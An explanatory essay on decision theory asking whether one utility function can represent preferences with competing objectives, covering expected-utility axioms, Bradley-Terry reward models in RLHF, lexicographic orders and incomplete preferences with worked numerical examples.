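# Can one utility function represent human preferences? Competing objectives, lexicographic orders and social choice

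## What it means to represent preferences by one number

A utility function assigns each option one real number so that the person it describes always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, and decision theorists use them to define consistent choice. People who train AI systems use human judgments to fit a very similar function, then build systems that score highly on it. Utility functions are attractive in practice because they turn choosing well into finding the largest number, and there are good mathematical tools for that.

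It is less obvious that numbers can represent preferences, because people want several things at once and those things compete. A cheaper building, for example, is usually plainer. Even so, a single number can often represent the preferences of someone who cares about both cost and looks. Explaining why requires some formal tools.

### Putting options in order

A preference relation is a record, for one person or group, of which of any two options is at least as good as the other. Someone strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B for her, but B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

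A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone comparing a world in which two more people can read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. Completeness requires her to have a view. If an economist equates preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may never have made that judgment.

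The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B. She wanted every trade, but she ends up with her old stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that some sum of money is always small enough to be worth paying for the better stamp, which is already a claim about how she trades one good thing against another.

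Competing objectives give some reason to doubt that preferences are transitive. Suppose a buyer looks at speed when she compares cars A and B, at safety when she compares B and C, and at beauty when she compares A and C. She might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that in cases like this there is no reason why her preferences should be transitive. John Broome thinks that a fully described car is equally desirable whatever it is compared with. If the comparison does change what the buyer gets, he thinks the description of the option should include that change.

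With a finite number of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Such a relation puts the options in order, with ties sharing a place, and numbering the places from the bottom gives a utility function. With infinitely many options, the two conditions are no longer enough, as the lexicographic orders in the next section show.

A utility function of this kind is called ordinal because only the order of its numbers matters. Any other numbers in the same order represent the same preferences, so it makes no sense to average them. For example, if one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has utilities 0 and 5, an even chance between the first pair averages 3 and an even chance between the second pair averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second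 pair now has the higher average.

### Measuring with lotteries

The distances between the numbers have meaning only if we also consider choices involving risk. A lottery here is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Frank Ramsey proposed using lotteries to measure how strongly people want things in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* made the method standard in economics.

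Suppose someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has utility 3/4. If she had been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was 1/10, Bangkok's utility would have been 1/10, only slightly above Amsterdam's.

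That calculation adds up each outcome's utility times its probability, and the sum is the lottery's expected utility. The method assumes that people value lotteries this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four axioms about preferences alone. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries.

The continuity axiom is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some chance mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. The break-even point for Bangkok is an example. Some people reject the axiom when C is terrible. Many say, for instance, that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a good reply, which is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

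Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because she gets the same thing on tails either way. The axiom has had critics since 1953, when the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it without seeming unreasonable.

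The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok has to get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units, but whichever of two temperature gaps is larger on one scale is also larger on the other.

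The proof follows the holiday example. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and that chance is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is. For example, Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. She must therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, because 40 per cent is more than 3/8. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

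The number summarises preferences the person already has. It does not measure pleasure, and the person need not calculate anything. It also does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may share every break-even point above, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their preferences over lotteries do not reveal this difference.

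Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose sensible means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. It does not list having several objectives as a challenge in itself.

### Several objectives, one number

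Suppose a client scores four designs for a building on economy and on looks, with higher scores better.

| Design | Economy (x) | Looks (y) | Average of x and y | x times y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D, but no design dominates A, B or C. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Switching from any of them to a design that is better on one objective means doing worse on another.

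Dominance rules out D but does not rank the other options. If we treat every remaining conflict as a tie, a small loss on one objective can cancel a large gain on another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out. More seriously, A would tie with both B and D, although B is plainly better than D. That breaks transitivity, so no utility function could represent the result.

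To choose from the front, the client needs a way to trade economy against looks. A rule that turns scores on several objectives into one number is called a scalarisation. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its exchange rate between objectives is constant, so with equal weights, one point of looks always makes up for one point of economy.

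The rate at which a client would trade one objective for another can also vary between designs, as long as it is definite at each one. Suppose the client's utility is u = x times y. At design A, where looks are plentiful and economy is scarce, a little more economy is worth nine times as much to her as the same amount of looks. At C the reverse is true, and at B she trades them one for one. Her objectives compete, but she can compare any two designs, her preferences contain no cycles, and a utility function represents them. If she also ranks lotteries by the expected value of x times y, her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

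She likes B best, but no weighted sum of these scores ranks it first. If economy has weight w, between 0 and 1, and looks has weight 1 − w, then B scores 4, A scores 9 − 8w and C scores 1 + 8w. At least one of A and C always scores 5 or more.

The product xy ranks the designs in the same order as the sum log x + log y, so whether a utility function counts as a weighted sum depends on the scores one starts from. But the two can rank lotteries differently. Compare a design that scores 2 on both objectives with a gamble that has an even chance of scoring 1 on both or 3 on both. The expected product is 4 for the sure design and 5 for the gamble, so the client prefers the gamble. Someone who maximised the expected sum of logarithms would choose the sure design. Adding up separate utilities for separate objectives requires strong assumptions about the objectives' independence from one another,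 and this client's preferences do not satisfy them.

She would have no utility function if she had no exchange rate between her objectives, either because one always comes first or because she has no answer when asked to trade one for another.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Machine learning researchers adopted the single number because they needed something to maximise. Nobody can write down in full what makes a chatbot's answer good, but people can often say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers use these comparisons to adjust a language model (a program that generates text) after it has learned from a large body of writing.

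The procedure, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, starts with comparisons. Annotators see a prompt and two responses, and pick the better one. The engineers then assume that each response has a hidden score r, and that the scores govern the choices by a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

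Two options with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If annotators choose A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the formula implies that they choose A over C nine times in ten, because the odds multiply. It also rules out cycles, in which annotators usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

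A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Engineers fit it by maximizing the probability it assigns to the recorded choices. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other response. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

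Then the engineers train the language model to produce responses with a high expected score, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If two responses were equally likely at first and their scores differ by half a point, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 10. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on behaviour.

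In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on these methods, Nathan Lambert says the field relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify using a single score. He argues that almost none of the theorem's conditions hold there, because preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that are reduced to one number. The first three objections are serious if true, and experiments are needed to test them. The last is weaker, because the client with the four designs satisfies every axiom even though one number combines her two dimensions.

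The distances between scores also fail to measure how much people prefer one response to another, even when their preferences are steady. Training maximises an expected score, which treats these distances as meaningful, but annotators only compare one response with another, never a response with a lottery. The distances therefore come from how often people choose one response over another. Nearly everyone would rather have eleven dollars than ten, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices would put the two sums very far apart, while the break-even method would put them close together.

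The choices also come from many people. If 60 per cent of annotators always prefer A and 40 per cent always prefer B, A's fitted lead over B is the same as if one wavering person picked A six times in ten. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. They argue that when people really do disagree, fitting the score combines their preferences without making explicit the choice of how to combine them.

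### Four different claims

The claim that one number cannot capture what people want has at least four possible meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

- No utility function exists. The preference relation has gaps or cycles, or it is one of the infinite orders that no assignment of real numbers can match.
- A utility function exists, but it is not a weighted sum of the scores on the separate objectives. The client who multiplies economy by looks is a case of this.
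- A utility function exists, but it is not a sum of step-by-step rewards. In reinforcement learning an agent receives a number, the reward, at each step and maximises the expected total. Bowling and colleagues prove that the four axioms are enough for a utility function over whole histories of what the agent sees and does, while a reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom.
- A utility function exists for each person, but not for the group. Every member may satisfy all four axioms while the group's majority preferences run in a circle. Adding up the members' utilities would avoid the circle, but only after somebody had decided how one person's unit compares with another's.

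## Lexicographic orders that no real-valued function can represent

A person has lexicographic preferences if she compares options on one objective first and considers a second only when they tie on the first. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Someone who ranks cars by safety and then by speed prefers the safer of two cars, however small the difference in safety and however much faster the other car is. She can compare any two cars, and her preferences contain no cycles, but no real-valued utility function can represent them if safety can take any value on a continuous scale.

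The economist Gérard Debreu published this result in 1954 in the collection *Decision Processes*. His chapter was mainly about when a utility function does exist. Suppes (1955), reviewing the collection, mentioned the lexicographic example in a single parenthetical sentence.

### The proof

Suppose each car has a safety score and a speed score, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 10, and some function u represents the buyer's preferences. For any safety score x, the buyer prefers the fastest car to the slowest, so u(x, 10) is greater than u(x, 0), and these two numbers are the ends of an interval on the real line. If y is a higher safety score than x, the buyer prefers even the slowest car at y to the fastest car at x, so u(y, 0) is greater than u(x, 10). The whole interval for y therefore lies above the whole interval for x.

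So each safety score needs its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, such as 7/3, so we can pick a different fraction from each. But all the fractions fit into a single endless list (first, second, third and so on), and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers from 0 to 10 do not. There are too many safety scores for each to have its own fraction, so u cannot exist.

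The proof does not assume that u is smooth or even continuous, so it rules out discontinuous functions too. It also uses only two speeds, so the result holds even if the second objective is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the car has a radio. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that a square contains as many points as a line. Every car could therefore have its own real number, but no assignment of numbers would put all the cars in the right order.

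Debreu showed, roughly, that preferences over options like these have a utility function if they are complete, transitive and free of sudden reversals. The last condition means that if the buyer prefers one car to another, she also prefers any car close enough to the first over the other. Lexicographic preferences break this condition. The buyer prefers a car with safety 5 and speed 1 to one with safety 5 and speed 0, but if the first car's safety falls at all, she prefers the second.

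Some textbooks left this condition out. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticized finance texts, including one by Fama and Miller, for treating completeness and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function over bundles of goods.

### Steps, weights and countable sets

Completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function for any set of options that can be put in a single list, even an endless one. One such function gives the first option in the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An option's utility is the total weight of the options ranked below it. If A is preferred to B, then B and every option ranked below B are also ranked below A, so A's utility is higher. This construction also works for lexicographic preferences.

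Many everyday choices involve a finite number of options. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) discusses the example of a traveller who cares first about whether to leave now or next month, and then about which city to visit and how to get there. With two dates, three cities and two means of transport, she has only twelve possible holidays, which she can number in order of preference.

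For cars, a simpler method is to give safety a very large weight. Let u = M × safety + speed, and suppose safety is measured in steps of 0.01. One step of safety must outweigh the whole range of speed, which is 10, so M × 0.01 must be greater than 10. Any M above 1000 is enough.

| Car | Safety | Speed | 1000 × safety + speed | 1001 × safety + speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.01 | 0 | 5010 | 5015.01 |
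| Q | 5.00 | 10 | 5010 | 5015.00 |
| R | 5.000001 | 0 | 5000.001 | 5005.001 |

With a weight of 1001 on safety, the weighted sum correctly ranks P above Q. But it scores R almost ten points below Q, even though the buyer prefers R because it is safer by a millionth of a point. Ranking R correctly would take a weight above ten million, and that weight would also fail for a small enough difference in safety. For any weight M, a car that is safer by 1/M gains one point for safety and can lose ten for speed. If differences in safety can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight ranks every pair of cars as the buyer does.

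These mistakes occur only in near ties, though. With M = 1001, the weighted sum can rank two cars differently from the buyer only if their safety scores differ by less than 0.01. If nobody can measure safety that finely, the mistakes have no practical effect. A utility function can also represent every ranking inside a computer, because a computer can hold only finitely many different scores.

Now suppose safety comes in whole numbers but speed has no upper limit. No weighted sum of safety and speed represents the buyer's preferences, because however much weight safety gets, a fast enough car can outscore a safer one. But u = safety + speed/(1 + speed) does represent them. The second term rises with speed but never reaches 1, so speed only decides between equally safe cars.

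### Three outcomes and the chance of an accident

Adding risk brings back the original problem, because probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts even when outcomes cannot. Suppose a driver can arrive safely and fast, arrive safely but slowly, or have an accident. She wants the lowest chance of an accident and, if two routes tie on that, the highest chance of arriving fast. The slow route is always safe. On the fast route she arrives safely with probability p and otherwise has an accident.

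She prefers the slow route if p is anything less than 1 and the fast one if p is exactly 1, so no value of p makes the two routes equally good. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires such a value. Her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other three axioms.

A driver who maximizes expected utility might instead assign 1 to a safe, fast trip, 0 to a safe, slow trip and −999 to an accident. If p is the chance that the fast route is safe, its expected utility is p − 999(1 − p), or 1000p − 999. This exceeds the slow route's 0 when p is above 0.999, so she takes the fast route if the chance of an accident is below one in a thousand. Changing −999 to −999,999 raises the break-even point to 0.999999. No finite penalty raises it to 1, whereas the lexicographic driver refuses the fast route at every p below 1.

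Because her preferences violate the continuity axiom, she has no *expected* utility function. Debreu's argument proves the stronger result that she has no utility function over lotteries at all. At every probability of an accident below 1, she would rather arrive fast than slowly if she avoids an accident. Each of these probabilities would therefore need its own interval of real numbers, just as each safety score did.

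Shakerinava and colleagues generalize the example. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity must then fail unless the person is indifferent between all the safe outcomes. Peter Fishburn, in *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty*, shows that it takes two utility functions, applied in order, to represent the preferences of someone who would not accept any extra risk of death for ten dollars.

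### Vectors in place of numbers

Keeping one number and making the accident infinitely bad doesn't work, as Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which carry a risk of a fatal reaction of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The third is clearly the right choice. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory treats them as equally good.

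Two numbers can represent these preferences if the second matters only when the first is tied. For the driver, a safe, fast trip gets (0, 1), a safe, slow trip (0, 0) and an accident (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is then minus the chance of an accident. If the fast route is safe with probability p, its expected pair is (−(1 − p), p), so the driver prefers a safe, slow trip unless p is 1. The doctor's three drugs get −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first number, so the doctor chooses the third.

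In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if someone's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, a vector of expected utilities can represent them even when continuity fails. The person ranks two lotteries by the first entry in which their vectors differ. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the vector has one entry.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) shows that n outcomes never require more than n − 1 levels. For example, the driver's lotteries over three outcomes fill a triangle with one outcome at each corner. Lotteries with the same chance of an accident lie on a line parallel to the side that joins the two safe outcomes. The first utility function ranks these lines and the second ranks the points along each line, which leaves nothing for a third to rank. In general, the lotteries over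 n outcomes form an (n − 1)-dimensional space, and every level uses up at least one dimension. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be infinitely many levels unless an extra axiom rules them out.

Adding any multiple of the first utility function to the second leaves the ranking unchanged, because the second matters only when options tie on the first. The driver's accident could score (−1, 1000) instead of (−1, 0) without affecting any of her choices. So it makes no sense to ask how bad the accident is on the scale that measures speed.

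In 1971, Fishburn gave a shorter derivation of Hausner's theorem in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. He traced the levels to differences in preference that belong to separate classes. In the driver's case, the gap between arriving slowly and having an accident is in a higher class than the gap between arriving fast and arriving slowly. Even a tiny chance of the larger gap outweighs the smaller one. Fishburn surveyed work in the area in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974).

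In 1960, the economist John Chipman proposed a more general theory. He proved that any complete and transitive preference relation, on any set of options and without any assumptions about lotteries, has a lexicographic representation, though each option may need a sequence of numbers longer than an ordinary infinite list. Chipman also used short sequences in economics. Blume and colleagues describe his model of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. In a variant, she first maximises her chance of reaching a target level of wealth. Chipman offered this as an explanation of why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

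A single number can also represent these preferences if it need not be real. Let ε be a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, and let u = safety + ε × speed. Any difference in safety outweighs any difference in speed multiplied by ε, so u represents the buyer's preferences. Mathematicians call number systems with such infinitesimals non-Archimedean, and Rizza has constructed uncountably many utility functions of this kind for the lexicographic order on the plane. Using infinitesimals mostly simplifies the notation, because specifying a value of u still takes two real numbers.

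Vectors can also represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, dropped both completeness and continuity and still obtained a representation, built from many lexicographic ones.

### Does anyone rank this way?

Economists tend to find lexicographic preferences hard to believe. *Morality, Prudence, Desire*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, observes that someone who put lifespan first would have to spend all her time and money protecting herself. Smith's example resembles that of crossing a street for a ten-dollar bill. Many people would take a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, despite the small risk of a fatal accident.

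The lower objectives would also hardly ever matter. If a buyer ranks cars by safety first, speed matters only when two cars tie on safety. Two safety scores drawn at random from a continuous scale tie with probability zero. Even if rounding to two decimal places leaves 1001 equally likely scores, speed decides only about one comparison in a thousand.

Continuity is harder to test than these examples suggest. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, call it empirically untestable, and we can see why when the driver turns down a one-in-a-million risk. She may have strict priorities, or she may give an accident a utility of minus ten million. Offering her a smaller risk would distinguish the two, but if she refused that as well, a larger penalty would explain it. But if she knowingly takes a small extra risk to save time, she does not give safety strict priority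 over time. Experiments can address the separate question of whether people choose lexicographically when no risk is involved.

The objection is strongest when the first objective is a probability that nearly every action changes a little, and weaker when ties are common. Shakerinava and colleagues mention tasks in which reaching a goal comes first and saving time second. If several plans are certain to reach the goal, time decides between them. They accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases in which trade-offs are inappropriate, and that such cases may be uncommon.

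Michael Huemer thinks that strict priorities have problems however their defenders treat risk. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010), he considers a donor who ranks the creation of great art above any amount of poverty relief. If the priority applies whenever there is any chance of a masterpiece, all charitable money should go to art, because training almost anyone as an artist has some tiny chance of producing one. If it applies only when a masterpiece is certain, it never applies. The remaining option is to apply it only above some threshold probability between zero and one.

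### Thresholds and their costs

One kind of threshold applies to the safety score itself. Suppose the buyer considers a car safe enough if it scores at least 8, prefers these cars to all others, and compares cars within each group by speed. Speed then matters much more often. A utility function can also represent her preferences again, because safety now has only two levels. For example, she can take the car's speed and add 11 points if the car is safe enough. But a car that scores 7.99 then loses to every car that scores 8, however slow, and a car that scores 10 is treated as no safer than one that scores 8.

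Under risk, a cutoff on scores doesn't answer the objection. If the buyer must choose between lotteries, she first maximizes her chance of getting a car above the cutoff, and even the smallest difference in that chance overrides any difference in speed. She could ignore small differences, but Fishburn (1976) notes that such thresholds can produce cyclic preferences.

The other approach is to ignore risks below a certain size. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance when combined with other tools from decision theory. According to Smith, he combines multidimensional utilities with the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore. The trip to the pharmacy is then permissible because its risk is below the threshold, and saving a life still takes priority over preventing any number of headaches.

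However, small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the driver is considering two trips, each with a 0.0006 chance of a fatal accident. Each trip is permissible, whether or not she makes the other. Together they carry a risk of about 0.0012, so making both is forbidden. Huemer thinks this violates the obvious principle that doing two things cannot be wrong if each is permissible regardless of the other.

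The donor has the reverse problem. Suppose she has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake because the money would do more good for the poor, but together the gifts pass the threshold and she ought to make both. So what she should do depends on whether she counts this as one gift or two.

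A threshold on risk also breaks the independence axiom, which strict lexicographic preferences satisfy. Suppose the driver accepts any risk up to 0.001, and the fast route has a 0.002 chance of an accident. She prefers the slow, safe route. But she would rather toss a coin between the two routes than take the slow one for certain, because the coin toss carries an acceptable risk of 0.001 and gives her nearly an even chance of arriving fast. This violates independence, because the coin toss replaces half of the slow route with something she likes less. Shakerinava and colleagues make the same point about constrained optimisation in general, which violates both continuity and independence, while lexicographic optimisation violates only continuity.

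Smith agrees that ignoring small risks could, at worst, bring down the whole framework. One difficulty is that any large risk is a collection of small ones. An accident with a chance of 0.002 could happen in twenty ways, each with a chance of 0.0001, and a driver who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how improbable. The theory then needs two measures of risk, one for deciding what to ignore and the other for calculating expected utility.

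The driver with a penalty of 999 avoids all this. If a fast arrival is worth 1, each of the two trips has an expected utility of 0.4 and both together have about 0.8, so her verdict does not depend on how she groups them. But she gives up the strict priority, because she would accept any risk of an accident for a large enough benefit.

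## Incomparable options and sets of utility functions

The buyer who puts safety first can rank any two cars, but other people with competing objectives cannot always do that. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to give her 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life, and the other 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second. But if she has no settled view about how many years of life better health is worth, the multiplication doesn't tell her which treatment she prefers.

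If someone prefers neither of two treatments to the other and doesn't find them equally good, the treatments are incomparable for her. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness but had doubts about it. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable, and they regarded the extent of this as a question of fact. They pointed out that economists' usual method at the time, drawing curves through equally good options, also required completeness. Without it, they wrote, utility would become something like a vector with many dimensions. They considered this approach more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not work it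 out.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. People violate the other axioms too, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Someone may never face a particular choice, or may find it too complex to judge, and he saw no reason why she must be able to compare the options to be rational.

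In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, she prefers the lottery, but she is unwilling to name the odds at which she would switch. The traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam did name such odds, which gave Bangkok a utility of exactly 3/4. If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, the cocoa drinker's answers show only that the utility of cocoa is between 1/4 and 3/4.

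If preferring an option just meant choosing it, preferences would automatically be complete, but *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) argues that a theory of what people want should allow for indecision. A person may be unclear about the options, or comparing them may take more time and effort than she can give.

### Telling indecision from indifference

Being undecided between two options can differ from finding them equally good. Suppose a job-seeker scores jobs on pay and on how interesting the work is, in that order, with higher scores better. Job A scores (3, 1) and job B scores (1, 3), and she prefers neither. Job A's employer then improves the offer slightly on both counts, to A+ = (3.1, 1.1).

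She prefers A+ to A because it is better in both respects. If A and B were equally good, she would also have to prefer A+ to B, since anything better than A is better than anything equally good. But with the extra tenth of a point she still has no preference between A+ and B, so A and B were not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated the pattern as a mark of what he called incommensurable options, and Ruth Chang later started from it to reach a different conclusion. The argument assumes transitivity, so it doesn't work against someone who thinks that "equally good" is not always transitive.

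In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a general way to tell indifference from indecision. Karni and Vierø use a definition they describe as equivalent, in which two options are equally good for a person if every option better than either one is also better than the other. If she prefers neither and they fail this test, she cannot compare them. A and B fail it because A+ is better than A but not better than B.

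According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, the economist and statistician L. J. Savage knew that the distinction is hard to draw, and he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because nobody prefers A to B and B to A at once. For the job-seeker, however, it isn't transitive. A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, but A+ *is* preferred to A. Redefining the relation restores completeness but loses transitivity, so there is still no utility function.

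Treating indecision as a tie can also mislead a reward model. If annotators pick A over B half the time, a Bradley-Terry model gives A and B the same score. If they pick A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, the model must predict that they will also pick A+ over B 95 per cent of the time. But annotators who find A+ and B incomparable might still split almost evenly. One learning model from 2026 has a separate "incomparable" label for such pairs.

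### One utility function that works in one direction

Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions it must satisfy. If a person prefers one lottery to another, the function must give the preferred lottery a higher expected utility, and if she finds two lotteries equally good, it must give them the same expected utility. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns values to lotteries that she cannot compare.

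Suppose the job-seeker is sure that pay deserves between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight, but has no view about where in that range. She prefers one job to another only if the first scores at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at some. Each job's score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Weight on pay 1/4 | Weight on pay 1/2 | Weight on pay 3/4 |
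|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| A+ | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

At every weight, A+ scores higher than A, and C scores higher than both A and B. But A+ scores higher than B only when the weight on pay is above 0.475, so she cannot compare A+ and B. Job A would have to improve by about a full point on both objectives before she preferred it to B.

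The equal-weight column is a utility function in Aumann's sense. It agrees with all her preferences, but it also places A+ above B, although she has no preference between them. A weight of 0.6 would also agree with all her preferences, and it would place A above B by 2.2 to 1.8. Someone who saw only one of these columns could not tell which differences reflect a preference and which reflect an arbitrary choice of weight.

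The function can still help her decide, even though it doesn't represent her preferences. If she takes the job with the highest score in the equal-weight column, she will never choose a job when she prefers another available one.

Aumann (1964) corrected the original paper because its Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two do for the job-seeker, or if either of two stronger conditions replaces the original continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. A further correction appeared in 2019.

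### When every function has to agree

We can also represent the gaps in a preference ranking by keeping the whole set of utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that this is always possible under conditions close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A pseudonymous manuscript with the same title, Manolo (2002), sets out the result in detail.

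The prizes must form a compact metric space, which can be any finite list of prizes or any range of money that includes its top and bottom, such as $0 to $1,000. Preferences over lotteries must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. The preferences must also satisfy the independence axiom and a new version of continuity. Under this version, if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach lotteries p and q respectively, then p is at least as good as q.

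The theorem is that preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. This is a multi-utility representation. She strictly prefers p if no function in the set places it below q and at least one places it above. If two functions disagree, p and q are incomparable.

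This continuity axiom differs from the one in the original theorem, which required some lottery between a better and a worse option to be as good as the option in between. The cocoa drinker violates that version because, over a range of odds, she finds the lottery neither better than cocoa, nor worse, nor equally good. She can satisfy the new version, which requires only that a preference that holds at every step of a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. Together, the utility functions in her set give cocoa every value in some interval between 1/4 and 3/4.

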